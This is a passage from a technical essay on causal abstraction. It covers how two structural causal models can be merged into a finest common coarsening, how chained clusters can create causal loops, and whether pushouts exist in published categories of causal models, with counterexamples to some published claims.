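|---|---|---|
| LDL low | 20% | 10% |
| LDL high | 30% | 20% |

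Both models are consistent because they merge no causes. Total cholesterol, defined here as the number of kinds that are high, is a coarsening of both. It merges high LDL alone, which carries a 30 percent risk, and high HDL alone, which carries a 10 percent risk. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum in this way if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

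How far one can coarsen the causes depends on which effects one wants to predict. If heart disease is the only effect of interest, the coarsest consistent model merges "both low" with "both high", since each carries a risk of 20 percent. It records LDL minus HDL rather than their sum. But if each kind of cholesterol also caused a disease of its own, a model that predicted all three diseases would have to distinguish all four combinations.

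### The abstract invariance condition

Total cholesterol violates what Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the **abstract invariance condition**. The condition requires that if two fine states have the same coarse state, then computing the value of each cluster of variables from its causes in either state gives the same coarse value, for every setting of the noise.

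This condition is stricter than consistency because it compares outcomes under each noise setting separately, while consistency compares only probabilities. Model B in the xor example is consistent but violates the condition. If the coin came up 0, changing x from 0 to 1 changes Y₂ from 0 to 1, even though Y₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for both values of x. The difference matters for counterfactual questions, such as whether Y₂ would have been different in a particular case if x had been different.

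If A and B use the same clusters of variables and both satisfy the stricter condition, their finest common coarsening also satisfies it, by the same chain argument with the noise held fixed. The common refinement now satisfies it too. If both models merge two fine states, then under any noise setting those states give the same outcome in A and the same outcome in B, and therefore the same pair of outcomes. For example, the parity and remainder models of multiplication from the first section together give each number's remainder on division by six, which is an equally sound model of multiplication. The xor problem therefore arises only for models that are right on average but not in every case.

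Many useful summaries violate the condition. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of two insurance companies that offer three plans. Insurers approve claims with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. An analyst who keeps only "cheap" or "expensive" can't determine how do(cheap) affects approval, since the approval probability is 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under the other.

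Their solution, a **projected abstraction**, treats the lost detail as noise. Setting the coarse variable to "cheap" means choosing a cheap plan at random, in the proportions each company offers. The first company offers plan 1 to 40 percent of its customers and plan 2 to 10 percent, so a cheap plan is plan 1 with probability 0.8. The chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company offers the two plans in the opposite proportions, so its chance of approval is 0.26.

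This changes the causal graph. In the fine model the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model the company still affects approval after someone has set the plan to "cheap", so the graph needs an arrow from company to approval. In general, Xia and Bareinboim add arrows from the causes of a lossy variable to its effects, and a hidden common cause between any two of its effects. They tested this on images of coloured digits, reducing each image to whether its shade was light or dark. A neural network constrained by the ordinary graph never learned the right answer, even with more data. With the added arrows, its error fell as the data grew, and stayed below that of a network trained on the full images.

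Projected abstractions would also let A and B agree on any shared coarsening of a cause. If both take their weights from the same population, averaging within either model's blocks and then across them gives the same result as averaging over all the fine causes at once. But the predictions hold only for that population. If the first company stopped offering plan 1, the effect of its cheap plans would drop from 0.74 to 0.1, even though no plan had changed. A consistent model avoids this problem because it gives the same prediction for every mixture of the causes in a block.

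### How interventions shrink what two models share

Interventions also affect which fine states can occur, and therefore the compatibility graph. Let X be the air pressure, high or low, and Y the reading of a barometer that always matches it (Y := X). Model A tracks X and model B tracks Y. Without intervention, the pressure and the reading are both high or both low, so the graph has two components, and the models share one bit if high and low pressure are equally common. Changing the pressure, do(X = x), doesn't change the graph, because the reading changes with it.

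Moving the needle by hand changes the result, because it produces high pressure with a low reading and low pressure with a high one, and these two states connect everything in the graph. Once do(Y ≠ X) is possible, A and B share nothing. Allowing further interventions can add fine states but can't remove any, so it can only merge components. A common coarsening derived from passive observation is therefore an upper limit on what the models share under intervention.

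Two causes that look different to an observer can also be equivalent under intervention. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define two partitions of a set of images. The observational partition groups images that are followed by a given behaviour with equal probability. The causal partition groups images that make the behaviour equally likely when an experimenter shows them. In their main example, seeing a horizontal bar promotes the behaviour. A vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but a hidden variable produces the bar and also promotes the behaviour. Both bars therefore help to predict the behaviour, so an observer may need four classes of image, one for each combination of bars. An experimenter needs only two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

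Their Causal Coarsening Theorem generalises this example, stating that for almost all distributions with a given observational partition, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. If A is the observer's model and B the experimenter's, B would then be the finest common coarsening of the two, and they would cross-cut only in exceptional cases. Chalupka and colleagues construct one such case with three images.

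As worded, however, the theorem is false. Suppose that two images are equally common and that a hidden fair coin affects both the image and the behaviour. The coin shows heads on a quarter of the occasions when the first image appears and on three quarters of those when the second does. The behaviour has these probabilities:

| | Tails | Heads | When observed | When an experimenter shows the image |
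|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second image | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The images give the same observed probabilities but have different effects. The effects remain different under small changes to the numbers that keep the observed probabilities equal, so such cases make up a non-negligible share of the distributions with this observational partition.

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) gives a later version, which it credits to a 2017 paper by Chalupka and co-authors, and extends it to continuous variables by binning them. This version instead fixes the causal partition and a partition that describes how the hidden variables relate to the causes. It avoids the problem because two causes with different effects would then look alike to an observer only by numerical coincidence.

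Chalupka and colleagues propose running one experiment for each observational class and applying the result to every image in the class. This saves a lot of work if images in the same class have equal effects. But it would assign the two images in the table the same effect, either 0.4 or 0.6, depending on which one the experimenter showed.

### When the two models permit different interventions

The closure proof assumes that both models cover every cause in the table. But each model has its own list of permitted interventions. A model can be consistent for every intervention on its list and still merge causes that it would have to separate if the list were longer.

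Suppose that A's users can't choose sluice setting b, and that settings b and c freeze the lake 50 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. A can still merge a with b, because its users will never discover that they differ. B can merge b with c, which are equivalent in B's terms. Both models are consistent for their own users, but the shared block {a, b, c} now contains settings that freeze the lake 20, 50 and 50 percent of the time.

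One can restore the guarantee by removing every intervention that only one model permits and then rebuilding the components. Each link in a chain then joins two causes that both models have to get right. In this example, that leaves settings a, c and d. Neither model merges any two of these, so the shared model keeps all three apart. It covers fewer interventions than before but distinguishes more finely among those that remain.

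The effects of interventions need the opposite treatment. If A's users can change the air pressure and B's users can move the needle, the compatibility graph has to include every state that either intervention can produce, because both really happen. Excluding needle movements because A doesn't permit them would bring back the shared bit, but A's users would then misread the barometer whenever one of B's users had moved the needle.

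The pollster's and the organiser's models both permit running the advertisements, and neither merges any of them, so the shared model can predict the total number of yes votes from the advertisements. If the organiser adds door-to-door canvassing in one district, the total changes, but the pollster's model has no variable for canvassing and does not distinguish elections with it from elections without it. The pollster and the organiser then face a similar choice. They can limit the shared model to elections without canvassing, or the pollster can add canvassing to A.

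## Shared variables and the causal loops that merging can create

The response tables in the last section had one cause and one effect. A structural causal model has many variables, and most of them are both causes and effects. Its users expect to be able to set one variable while the others follow their own equations. They also usually expect the graph of direct causes to have no loops, so that they can compute every variable after its causes. In the model that A and B share, users can still set one variable while the others follow their own equations, although a shared variable may cover more of the system than any variable of A or B. But the shared model's graph can have loops even if the graphs of A and B have none.

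### Chained clusters

Suppose A and B are both constructive abstractions, so each model computes each of its variables from a separate cluster of fine variables. Schooltink and Zennaro specify such an abstraction by choosing which fine variables to keep, which coarse variable each of them belongs to, and how the values of each cluster translate into values of its coarse variable. Two models can differ in any of these choices.

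Let the fine variables be three bits, a, b and c. Model A keeps a + b and c, so its clusters are {a, b} and {c}. Model B keeps a and b + c, so its clusters are {a} and {b, c}. The shared model can't have a variable that depends only on a and b, because B keeps b only in the sum b + c. It also can't have one that depends only on b and c, because A keeps b only in the sum a + b.

The clusters of the shared model come from a graph whose nodes are the clusters of A and B, with an edge between two clusters that share a fine variable. The fine variables in each connected component form a **chained cluster**. This is the compatibility graph with variables in place of states. Every cluster of A and B lies inside one chained cluster, and no finer grouping has this property. For the three bits, b links {a, b} to {b, c}, so all three variables form a single chained cluster. A fine variable that a model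 omits counts as a separate, single-valued cluster, so omitting it does not link other clusters to each other.

*Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) uses the same construction for data points, some of which a clustering can leave out. In its four-point example, merging overlapping clusters gives {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The paper ranks leaving a point out as finer than including it, so the combined clustering includes every point that either clustering includes. For causal models, leaving a variable out has to rank as coarser, because it discards information about that variable.

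### One shared variable for each chained cluster

The finest common coarsening of A and B has one variable for each chained cluster, and one can work out each variable separately. The proof assumes that every combination of fine values is a possible state, which is true if interventions can set all the fine variables.

A and B each sort the combinations of values of the fine variables in a chained cluster K into blocks. The components of the resulting compatibility graph are the values of the shared variable for K. We need to show that two fine states s and t belong to the same block of the finest common coarsening exactly when they have the same value on every chained cluster.

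1. Suppose s and t are in the same block. Then a chain of states leads from s to t, and each neighbouring pair agrees in A or in B. If two states agree in A, they agree on each of A's clusters, including those inside K. The same is true of B. Ignoring all variables outside K therefore turns the chain into a chain within K, so s and t have the same value on K.
2. Suppose s and t have the same value on every chained cluster. Then each chained cluster has its own chain from the values in s to the values in t. Change s into t one chained cluster at a time, following that cluster's chain and leaving the other variables alone. Every state along the way is possible, by assumption. Each step changes nothing that one of the two models can detect, so the steps together form a chain from s to t.

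In the example with three bits, A merges 100 with 010, and 101 with 011. B merges 010 with 001, and 110 with 101. Chaining these pairs together produces four blocks: {000}, {100, 010, 001}, {110, 101, 011} and {111}. The shared variable is therefore the total a + b + c. A and B have six states each, and the shared model has four.

Each shared variable has its own fine variables, so any one of them can be set without disturbing the others. This was not true of the two overlapping counts of black pixels in the first section. In the voting example, every social group overlaps every district, so all 99 ballots fall into one cluster, whose shared variable is the total number of yes votes. The two advertisements remain separate variables because neither the pollster nor the organiser merges them with anything.

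The product rule depends on the assumption about possible states. In the barometer example from the last section, each model omits the variable that the other keeps, so the rule implies that the models share nothing. That is wrong unless someone can move the needle by hand, because otherwise half the combinations never occur.

### Variables that drop out

Sometimes all the values of a chained cluster merge. Its shared variable then has only one value, and the shared model can omit it.

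Let x and y be bits, with each state written as (x, y), and suppose that A keeps only y while B keeps only x xor y. B's cluster {x, y} links the two variables. A merges (0, 0) with (1, 0), because y is 0 in both, and (0, 1) with (1, 1), because y is 1 in both. B merges (1, 0) with (0, 1), because x xor y is 1 in both. These merges connect all four states, so the two models have no information in common, although together they determine both x and y.

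Overlapping models can still share information, as the models of three bits share the total. Whether they do depends on how each model summarises its clusters. If both keep only xors of bits, the shared information consists of the xors that can be formed from A's variables and also from B's. If the models of three bits used xor instead of addition, they would share a xor b xor c. When one model has y and the other has x xor y, they have no such xor in common.

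The shared model loses information only about the variables in the chained cluster. If the system has a third bit z that both A and B keep as a separate variable, the shared model keeps z too, however much it discards about x and y.

### Coarsening a causal graph

Clustering affects the causal graph even when it discards no values. Suppose we merge a and d simply by treating the pair (a, d) as one variable, with a value for each combination. A user still knows the full fine state, but the graph no longer shows which member of the pair causes what. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that graphs of such clusters correspond to consistent abstractions whose value maps are one-to-one. The rest of this section considers clusters of this kind.

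Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, start from a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes and has no loops. To coarsen it, they group the variables into clusters and draw an arrow from one cluster to another if some variable in the first directly causes some variable in the second. The coarsening is valid if the new graph also has no loops. They prove that the original graph implies every independence between clusters that a valid coarsening implies.

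The main example is the path 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. Merging 3 and 4 is valid and gives 1 → 2 → {3, 4}. Merging 2 and 4 isn't valid, because 2 causes 3 and 3 causes 4, so {2, 4} and 3 would cause each other. A clustering of a path is valid when every cluster is an unbroken stretch, so 8 of the 15 possible clusterings of this path are valid.

The clustering that leaves all variables separate and the one that puts them all together are valid for every DAG. Whether any other clustering is valid depends on the arrows. Validity is therefore hard to check in practice, as *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) points out for genes, because people often cluster variables to avoid having to learn the arrows between them.

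### A loop that neither model has

Take four variables in which a causes b and c causes d, with no other causal links.

- Model A merges a with d. Its graph is c → {a, d} → b, which has no loop.
- Model B merges b with c. Its graph is a → {b, c} → d, which has no loop either.
- The chained clusters are {a, d} and {b, c}. The first has an arrow to the second because a causes b, and the second has an arrow to the first because c causes d.

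The finest clustering that A and B share has a loop, which makes it the only invalid one of the 15 ways to cluster these four variables. The only coarser clustering puts all four variables together. It is valid, but its graph has one node and no arrows, and the only possible intervention is to set all four variables at once.

The two models differ only in how they group variables. Both keep every value, so any two fine states remain distinct in each, and the finest common coarsening of the states is the fine model itself. The single cluster also keeps all of this information, but it loses every statement about what causes what.

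The loop arises because one arrow can enter a cluster at one variable while another leaves it from a different variable. It doesn't represent feedback, since nothing in the system affects its own causes. A's graph already has a misleading path of this kind, from c through {a, d} to b, although c has no effect on b. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) warns that clustering can add such connections, and that they can make it impossible to calculate an effect that could be calculated from the original graph. The path does little harm in A's graph, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible, and data on b and c will show that they are independent. B's graph has a similar path from a to d. When both clusters appear in the same graph, the arrows form a loop.

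This can happen with four variables but no fewer. With three, two models that cross-cut in their clusters must each merge a different pair, and the two pairs share a variable, so they combine into a single cluster.

### The coarsening lattice

A lattice is an ordered collection in which every two elements have a join and a meet. The partitions of a set form one. A sublattice is a part of a lattice that contains the larger lattice's join and meet of any two of its elements. Madaleno and colleagues take the join to be the finest common coarsening. In Theorem 3 of their preprint of 2 April 2026, they state that the valid coarsenings of any DAG form a lattice, "more specifically, a sublattice of the partition refinement lattice".

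The system with a → b and c → d is a counterexample to the second half of the theorem. Both A and B are valid coarsenings, but their join in the partition lattice is the clustering with the loop. The first half is correct. The preprint proves that common refinements are valid, so the valid coarsenings form a lattice. It then concludes that this is a sublattice of the partition lattice because the coarsenings are a subset of the partitions, but a subset can be a lattice with different joins. The preprint also describes the join as the "coarsest common coarsening", which would be the single cluster for every pair.

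The problem could not have shown up on the path 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, because if two models both cut a path into unbroken stretches, their finest common coarsening does too, as with the intervals in the second section. The same is true of any DAG with a directed path through all its variables. The abstract, in both the preprint and the published conference record, mentions only "the lattice structure of the underlying search space", which is accurate.

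The first version of *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) repeated the sublattice claim. The revised version corrects it, stating that common refinements are the same as in the partition lattice but common coarsenings may differ. It credits the correction to a paper on learning cluster graphs that Gaetano Tedesco and Alex Markham released in October 2026.

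The proof that a lattice still results has two steps.

1. **The common refinement of two valid clusterings is valid.** Its clusters are the overlaps between a cluster of A and a cluster of B. Suppose its graph had a loop. Replace each overlap on the loop with the cluster of A that contains it. This gives a closed route through A's graph, and since A's graph has no loops, the route must stay in one cluster of A. By the same argument it stays in one cluster of B. It therefore stays in a single overlap, which contradicts the assumption that it was a loop.
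2. **A finest valid common coarsening exists.** List all the valid clusterings that are coarser than both A and B. The list isn't empty, because the single cluster is on it. By step 1, the common refinement of everything on the list is valid. It is also still coarser than A and B, since each of their clusters lies inside one cluster of every clustering on the list and so inside one overlap. It is therefore on the list itself, and it is finer than every other entry.

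Acyclicity thus behaves in the opposite way to consistency. Merging two clusterings down to what they share can create a loop, while combining their details never does. Anyone who wants a shared model that is both consistent and acyclic has to check for loops separately.

The mistake does not affect the learning algorithm in *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*. The algorithm, RePaRe, starts with all variables in one cluster and repeatedly splits clusters, so it never needs the join of two clusterings, which may be invalid. Finding a common coarsening of two existing models does require the join.

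### Finding the finest valid clustering

Using the existence proof directly is impractical because the list of valid clusterings can be very long. A result from Madaleno and colleagues' paper on cycles leads to a faster method. They consider graphs that contain loops, such as models of feedback, and look for the finest clustering that removes them. If one path of arrows leads from u to v and another leads back, then u and v must be in the same cluster, because otherwise the two paths would form a loop between their clusters. Merging all such variables gives the strongly connected components of the graph. No loop can remain between these components, because any components on a loop could all be reached from one another and would therefore be a single component.

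Their example has five variables. X₁ affects X₂, the variables X₂, X₃ and X₄ form a feedback loop, and X₂ also affects X₅. The finest loop-free clustering is {X₁}, {X₂, X₃, X₄}, {X₅}. Only four of the 52 possible clusterings are valid: this one, the two that add either X₁ or X₅ to the loop's cluster, and the one that puts all five variables in a single cluster.

One can apply the same result to the graph of chained clusters:

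1. Chain the overlapping clusters of A and B together, for instance with union-find.
2. Draw the arrows between the chained clusters.
3. Merge every set of chained clusters that can all reach one another.

The result is the finest valid clustering that A and B share, because any shared clustering must keep each chained cluster whole, and any valid one must also keep together the chained clusters that step 3 merges. Step 3 takes time proportional to the size of the graph using Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm. In the four-variable system, step 1 gives {a, d} and {b, c}, and step 3 merges them.

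This method depends on knowing the arrows, and a single one can change the answer. The clustering {a, d} and {b, c} is invalid only because of the arrow from c to d, and it would be invalid however small the effect of c on d. Madaleno and colleagues describe two kinds of error that can occur when arrows are estimated from data. A false arrow can close a loop and merge clusters that should be separate, while a missed arrow can break a loop and split a cluster that should be whole.

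### Clusters learned from different interventions

Cross-cutting clusters can arise outside contrived examples. RePaRe, for instance, produces clusters from experiments, and its output depends on which interventions the experimenters carry out. It puts two variables in the same cluster when the same interventions affect both, where an intervention on a variable counts as affecting that variable. Each set of interventions defines a valid clustering.

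Madaleno and colleagues ran RePaRe on 20 variables from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which coloured light passes through two rotating polarisers. When they treated every intervention separately, RePaRe recovered the correct clusters. When they pooled the colour interventions and the polariser interventions, it produced four clusters but misplaced one variable, grouping the measured angle of the first polariser with the light readings behind the polarisers instead of with the other angles.

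If this one variable had not been misplaced, the pooled clustering would have been a coarser version of the detailed one. Instead, the two cross-cut, because the detailed clustering groups the first polariser's measured angle with its actual angle. Chaining them therefore merges all four angle variables with the light readings behind the polarisers, and the shared model loses the distinction between the polarisers and what they affect. The merge creates no causal loop, because the colour variables affect the light readings but nothing in the merged cluster affects the colour variables.

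Correct clusterings can produce a loop, however. Suppose that one laboratory can intervene on u₁ and u₂, and another on w₁ and w₂. Two further variables respond to them: x has the causes u₁, u₂ and w₁, and y has the causes u₁, w₁ and w₂. With unlimited data, RePaRe would give these clusters:

| | Clusters |
|---|---|
| First laboratory | {u₁, y}, {u₂}, {x}, {w₁, w₂} |
| Second laboratory | {w₁, x}, {w₂}, {y}, {u₁, u₂} |
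| Chained | {u₁, u₂, y}, {w₁, w₂, x} |

Each laboratory's graph is acyclic, but the two chained clusters form a cycle, because u₁ causes x, which gives an arrow from the first cluster to the second, and w₁ causes y, which gives an arrow back. The finest valid clustering that the laboratories share is again a single cluster. If they pooled their data instead, they could tell all six variables apart, because no two variables respond to the same subset of the four interventions.

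### Keeping the loop

A graph with a loop is arguably better than a single node. The clusters {a, d} and {b, c} form a loop only because of how A and B group the variables, so it may still be possible to reason with them.

Someone who has the equations can find the state of the system. Each cluster has an equation that computes its values from the other cluster and the noise. They can guess the values of {b, c}, compute {a, d} from the guess, compute {b, c} from the result, and then compute {a, d} again. Whatever the guess was, a, b and c are correct after the first round, and d is correct after the second. The procedure always works if the fine model is acyclic, because each round gives the correct value of at least the next variable in the causal order. An intervention on {a, d} replaces that cluster's equation with constants, which removes the loop.

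Often, though, people have only a graph and observational data, meaning data from a system that nobody has intervened on. If an acyclic cluster graph has no hidden common causes, one can calculate the effect of setting any cluster from such data. Loops can make this impossible. Suppose that a and c are independent fair coin flips, that b matches a 90 percent of the time, and that d matches c 90 percent of the time. Compare this with a system in which both arrows point the other way, so that b and d are the coin flips, a matches b 90 percent of the time, and c matches d 90 percent of the time. The two systems produce the same observational data. They also have the same cluster graph, with arrows in both directions between {a, d} and {b, c}. But setting a and d to 1 has different effects:

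| | Chance that b = 1 | Chance that c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a causes b, c causes d | 90% | 50% |
| b causes a, d causes c | 50% | 90% |

No method can calculate the effect of {a, d} on {b, c} from the cluster graph and the observations alone. Users of model A know which row applies, because its graph is c → {a, d} → b in the first system and has all the arrows reversed in the second. Users of model B can also tell the two systems apart. Keeping the loop therefore preserves the two clusters as separate variables, but users of the cluster graph can't answer a question that users of either original model could.

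Other loops do less harm. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends Pearl's do-calculus to cluster graphs with loops. The do-calculus has three rules for rewriting the probability of an outcome after an intervention, ideally into an expression that involves only observational data. Each rule applies when the causal graph has no connection of a certain kind between the variables. Many fine graphs can produce the same cluster graph, so Yvernes and colleagues allow a rewriting step only if it is correct in all the acyclic ones.

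In one example, the cluster graph contains a loop from Z to A to B and back to Z. Z and A each contain one variable, and B contains several. A cannot affect Z through B, although the cluster graph makes this look possible, because Z causes A and the method does not allow loops in the fine graph. The arrows into and out of B must therefore involve different variables in B. Because A does not affect Z, the effect of Z on a further cluster Y equals their association in observational data.

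Checking every compatible fine graph one at a time would take far too long. Yvernes and colleagues instead build one large graph containing every connection that could occur, search it for connections that would break a rule, and discard those that would force a loop among the fine variables. They also prove that shrinking any cluster of more than three variables to three doesn't change which rules apply. Someone who doesn't know how many variables a cluster contains can therefore assume three without drawing a false conclusion.

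Whenever one of their rules doesn't apply, the corresponding step is wrong in some compatible fine graph. They call this atomic completeness. It covers single steps, and they leave open whether sequences of steps can derive every effect that one could in principle calculate. Their rules also cover only interventions on whole clusters. The rules can't help a user of B who can set a without setting d, because the shared graph has only the cluster {a, d}.

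Real feedback requires a different approach. Madaleno and colleagues explain that in the five-variable example, reversing the feedback loop and adjusting its strengths gives exactly the same observational data, although the arrow from X₁ then leads to X₄ instead of X₂. The graph of clusters stays the same, and they prove that observational data always determine this graph for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. They rule out setting a single variable inside a loop because this could leave the equations without a solution, and even if a solution exists, the effect depends on the loop's direction. Setting all the variables in a loop at once causes neither problem.

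They also sketch a looser rule, under which a coarse graph could contain a loop only between variables that already form a loop in the fine model. They leave the details to future work. The rule would help two models that both describe a real feedback process. It would not permit the loop between {a, d} and {b, c}, because the fine model has no loops, so A and B would still share only the single cluster.

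## Pushouts in categories of causal models

In the last section, the most detailed acyclic model that A and B shared was a single cluster, but that was because the only permitted way to coarsen a model was to group variables. If a coarser model can also leave variables out, A and B share other acyclic models. The single cluster can't replace these, because using it means setting all four variables at once. It is then unclear whether any one shared model yields all the others.

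Category theory makes this question exact by treating causal models as objects and the permitted ways of coarsening them as maps, where following one map with another gives a further map. As with sets of states, a pushout of A and B is a shared coarsening from which exactly one map to each other shared coarsening agrees with the maps from A and B. A pushout always exists for sets, but whether one exists for causal models depends on what counts as a model and as a map. Ruling out some models can remove the pushout itself. Ruling out some maps can remove competing shared coarsenings, but it can also remove the pushout's maps to those that remain.

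If maps can only group variables, the lattice of valid clusterings guarantees a pushout. Constructive abstractions can also merge values and ignore a leftover cluster of variables.

### Two shared models and no acyclic pushout

This example reuses the last section's system, in which a and c are coin flips, b matches a 90 percent of the time, and d matches c 90 percent of the time. A's graph is c → (a, d) → b, and B's is a → (b, c) → d.

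With constructive abstractions as the maps, A and B share these two models:

- **a → (b, c)**, which omits d. A's users read a off the pair (a, d) and combine b with c. B's users ignore d.
- **c → (a, d)**, which omits b. A's users ignore b. B's users read c off the pair (b, c) and combine a with d.

Both graphs are acyclic, and in each case A's users and B's users arrive at the same values from every fine state. The interventions also agree:

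| Shared model | Intervention | In A | In B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → (b, c) | a = 1 | set (a, d) to (1, 0) or (1, 1) | set a to 1 | b = 1 with 90% probability, c stays a fair coin flip |
| a → (b, c) | (b, c) = (1, 1) | set b and c to 1 | set (b, c) to (1, 1) | a stays a fair coin flip |
| c → (a, d) | c = 1 | set c to 1 | set (b, c) to (0, 1) or (1, 1) | d = 1 with 90% probability, a stays a fair coin flip |
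| c → (a, d) | (a, d) = (1, 1) | set (a, d) to (1, 1) | set a and d to 1 | c stays a fair coin flip |

Other values work the same way. Without an intervention, the shared models give the right probabilities because their users read off some of the fine values. Setting both variables of a shared model fixes its whole state, leaving nothing to predict.

We also have to check interventions on the omitted variables. B's users can set d alone, and the model a → (b, c) correctly treats this as doing nothing, because d has no effects. The same holds for c → (a, d) when A's users set b alone. If A's users set c alone, they fix only half of the pair (b, c), so the intervention has no counterpart in a → (b, c) and the consistency equation doesn't apply to it.

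Suppose now that A and B had an acyclic pushout P. Both shared models would then be constructive abstractions of P.

1. P retains the values of all four variables, because one can compute a, b and c from it by way of a → (b, c), and d by way of c → (a, d).
2. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the finer model feeds at most one variable of the coarser one. Since a and d form one variable in A, they belong to the same variable of P. Since b and c form one variable in B, they also belong together.
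3. P can't combine all four in one variable, because that variable would have to feed both variables of a → (b, c).

P therefore has exactly two variables, (a, d) and (b, c), apart from any that never vary. Changing a changes the probability that b = 1, so (b, c) must depend causally on (a, d). Changing c changes the probability that d = 1, so (a, d) must also depend causally on (b, c). These dependencies form a cycle, so A and B have no acyclic pushout.

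Without a pushout, users have to choose among three options. The model a → (b, c) predicts the effect of a on b but omits d. The model c → (a, d) predicts the effect of c on d but omits b. The single cluster keeps all four values but predicts neither effect.

### Allowing the loop

The proof leaves one candidate, the looped model with the variables (a, d) and (b, c). Write U for the noise of each variable, g for the fine equation of b and f for the fine equation of d. The looped model then has the equations

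(a, d) = (U_a, f(c, U_d)), (b, c) = (g(a, U_b), U_c).

Equations with loops can be useless as a model. The pair x = y, y = x has many solutions, and for bits the pair x = y, y = 1 − x has none. But these equations have exactly one solution for every noise setting under each possible intervention:

- With no intervention, a = U_a and c = U_c, which then determine b = g(U_a, U_b) and d = f(U_c, U_d).
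- If someone sets (a, d) to (x, w), then c = U_c and b = g(x, U_b).
- If someone sets (b, c) to (y, z), then a = U_a and d = f(z, U_d).
- If someone sets both pairs, nothing is left to solve.

Many definitions of causal abstraction don't need acyclic models. Beckers and Halpern note that Rubenstein and colleagues require only that the equations have a unique solution with probability 1. They consider only acyclic models themselves, to simplify the exposition, but report that none of their definitions or results would change if they allowed cyclic ones.

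Once we admit models with unique solutions, the looped model is the pushout. Let Z be any other model that A and B share. The pair (a, d) is one variable of A and the pair (b, c) is one variable of B, so each pair contributes to at most one variable of Z. We can therefore compute each variable of Z from a separate set of the looped model's variables. The resulting map is consistent because we can carry out every intervention on the looped model in A, by setting (a, d) or by setting b and c together, and A is consistent with Z. The map is unique because every state of the looped model comes from a state of A, and A's map to Z determines its image.

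### When allowing loops doesn't help

This repair can fail even with three variables. Suppose a and c both cause b, and there are no other causal links. Let A keep the pair (a, b) and the variable c, and let B keep the variable a and the pair (b, c). One common coarsening of A and B has the single variable (a, b, c). Another omits b and keeps a and c as separate variables with no arrows. The second is consistent because b has no effects, so it doesn't matter how users set b.

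A pushout would have to retain all three values, since one could compute (a, b, c) from it. It would also need at least two variables, since a and c are separate in the model that omits b. But A forces a and b into one variable, and B forces b and c into one variable, so all three must be in the same variable. Therefore no pushout exists. Allowing loops makes no difference, because none of these graphs contains one.

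In the example with four variables, each chained cluster is a single variable of A or of B, but in the example with three, the chained cluster {a, b, c} is not a single variable of either. If A and B keep every value and each chained cluster is a single variable of at least one of them, the proof for the looped model works unchanged and shows that the model of chained clusters is the pushout. If the fine model is acyclic, the guess-and-recompute procedure from the last section ensures that the solutions are unique.

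Forbidding maps that ignore variables would also restore the pushout in the three-variable example. The model with separate a and c would no longer count as shared, and the single variable (a, b, c) would be the finest shared model left. But users would lose a model that correctly lets them set a without setting c.

### Published categories of causal models

Several papers define categories of causal models, which differ in what a map must preserve. For acyclic models, the counterexamples above settle the question of pushouts in most of these categories.

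*Causal Theories* (2013) is the most restrictive. Each of its categories of models has one fixed causal structure, and the maps translate the values of each variable in a way that respects the mechanisms. The thesis investigates which universal constructions exist in these categories, but A and B have different variables and graphs, so no such category contains both.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, allow the variables to change. Their objects are acyclic models with finitely many variables and values. A map from a detailed model to a coarse one has three parts:

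- an assignment of every detailed variable to a coarse variable, with no coarse variable left empty;
- a function that computes each coarse variable from the variables assigned to it;
- for each intervention on a coarse variable, a probability distribution over the detailed interventions that carry it out.

The third part specifies what an intervention on the coarse model involves. For total cholesterol, it could list the diets people use to change the total and how often they use each one.

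These maps don't have to be consistent. Rischel and Weichwald instead give each map an error, the largest distance between the coarse model's predictions and the detailed model's under any intervention. The error of two maps in succession is at most the sum of their errors. Without the errors, a model in which a causes b is isomorphic to one in which b causes a, meaning the two are equivalent as objects of the category. They have the same variables and values, so the maps that leave these unchanged are isomorphisms. A pushout would therefore determine the shared variables and their values but not the causal links between them.

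Keeping only the maps with zero error gives a category in which every map is consistent. The four-variable counterexample applies there with one change. Every variable needs an assignment, so the model a → (b, c) can't omit d. Instead, its maps assign d to the same coarse variable as a and ignore d's value. For the other shared model, the maps assign b to the same coarse variable as c. The rest of the proof is the same, so A and B have no pushout in this category either.

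By contrast, a 2022 definition by Otsuka and Saigo constrains the graphs. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, it requires the arrows of the detailed graph to correspond to arrows of the coarse graph. This rules out the step from A to a → (b, c), because the arrow from c to (a, d) would have to become an arrow from (b, c) to a. The counterexample therefore doesn't apply, and whether pushouts exist under this definition remains open. But Lorenz and Tull consider the definition better suited to equivalent models than to genuine abstraction.

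Lorenz and Tull define an abstraction by the queries on which two models must agree. A query might be the distribution of the outputs after someone sets a certain group of variables, and a version of the consistency equation must hold for each query. In constructive abstraction, the queries are interventions on whole clusters, so the four-variable counterexample applies directly.

They also define a stricter version, which requires the individual mechanisms to match as well as the answers to queries. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) had independently arrived at a definition that Lorenz and Tull identify with this version, after a correction. In Englberger and Dhami's category, one can coarsen a causal graph by merging two variables, or by deleting a variable that has arrows to at most one other variable and drawing arrows from its causes to its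 effect. The final graph must be acyclic.

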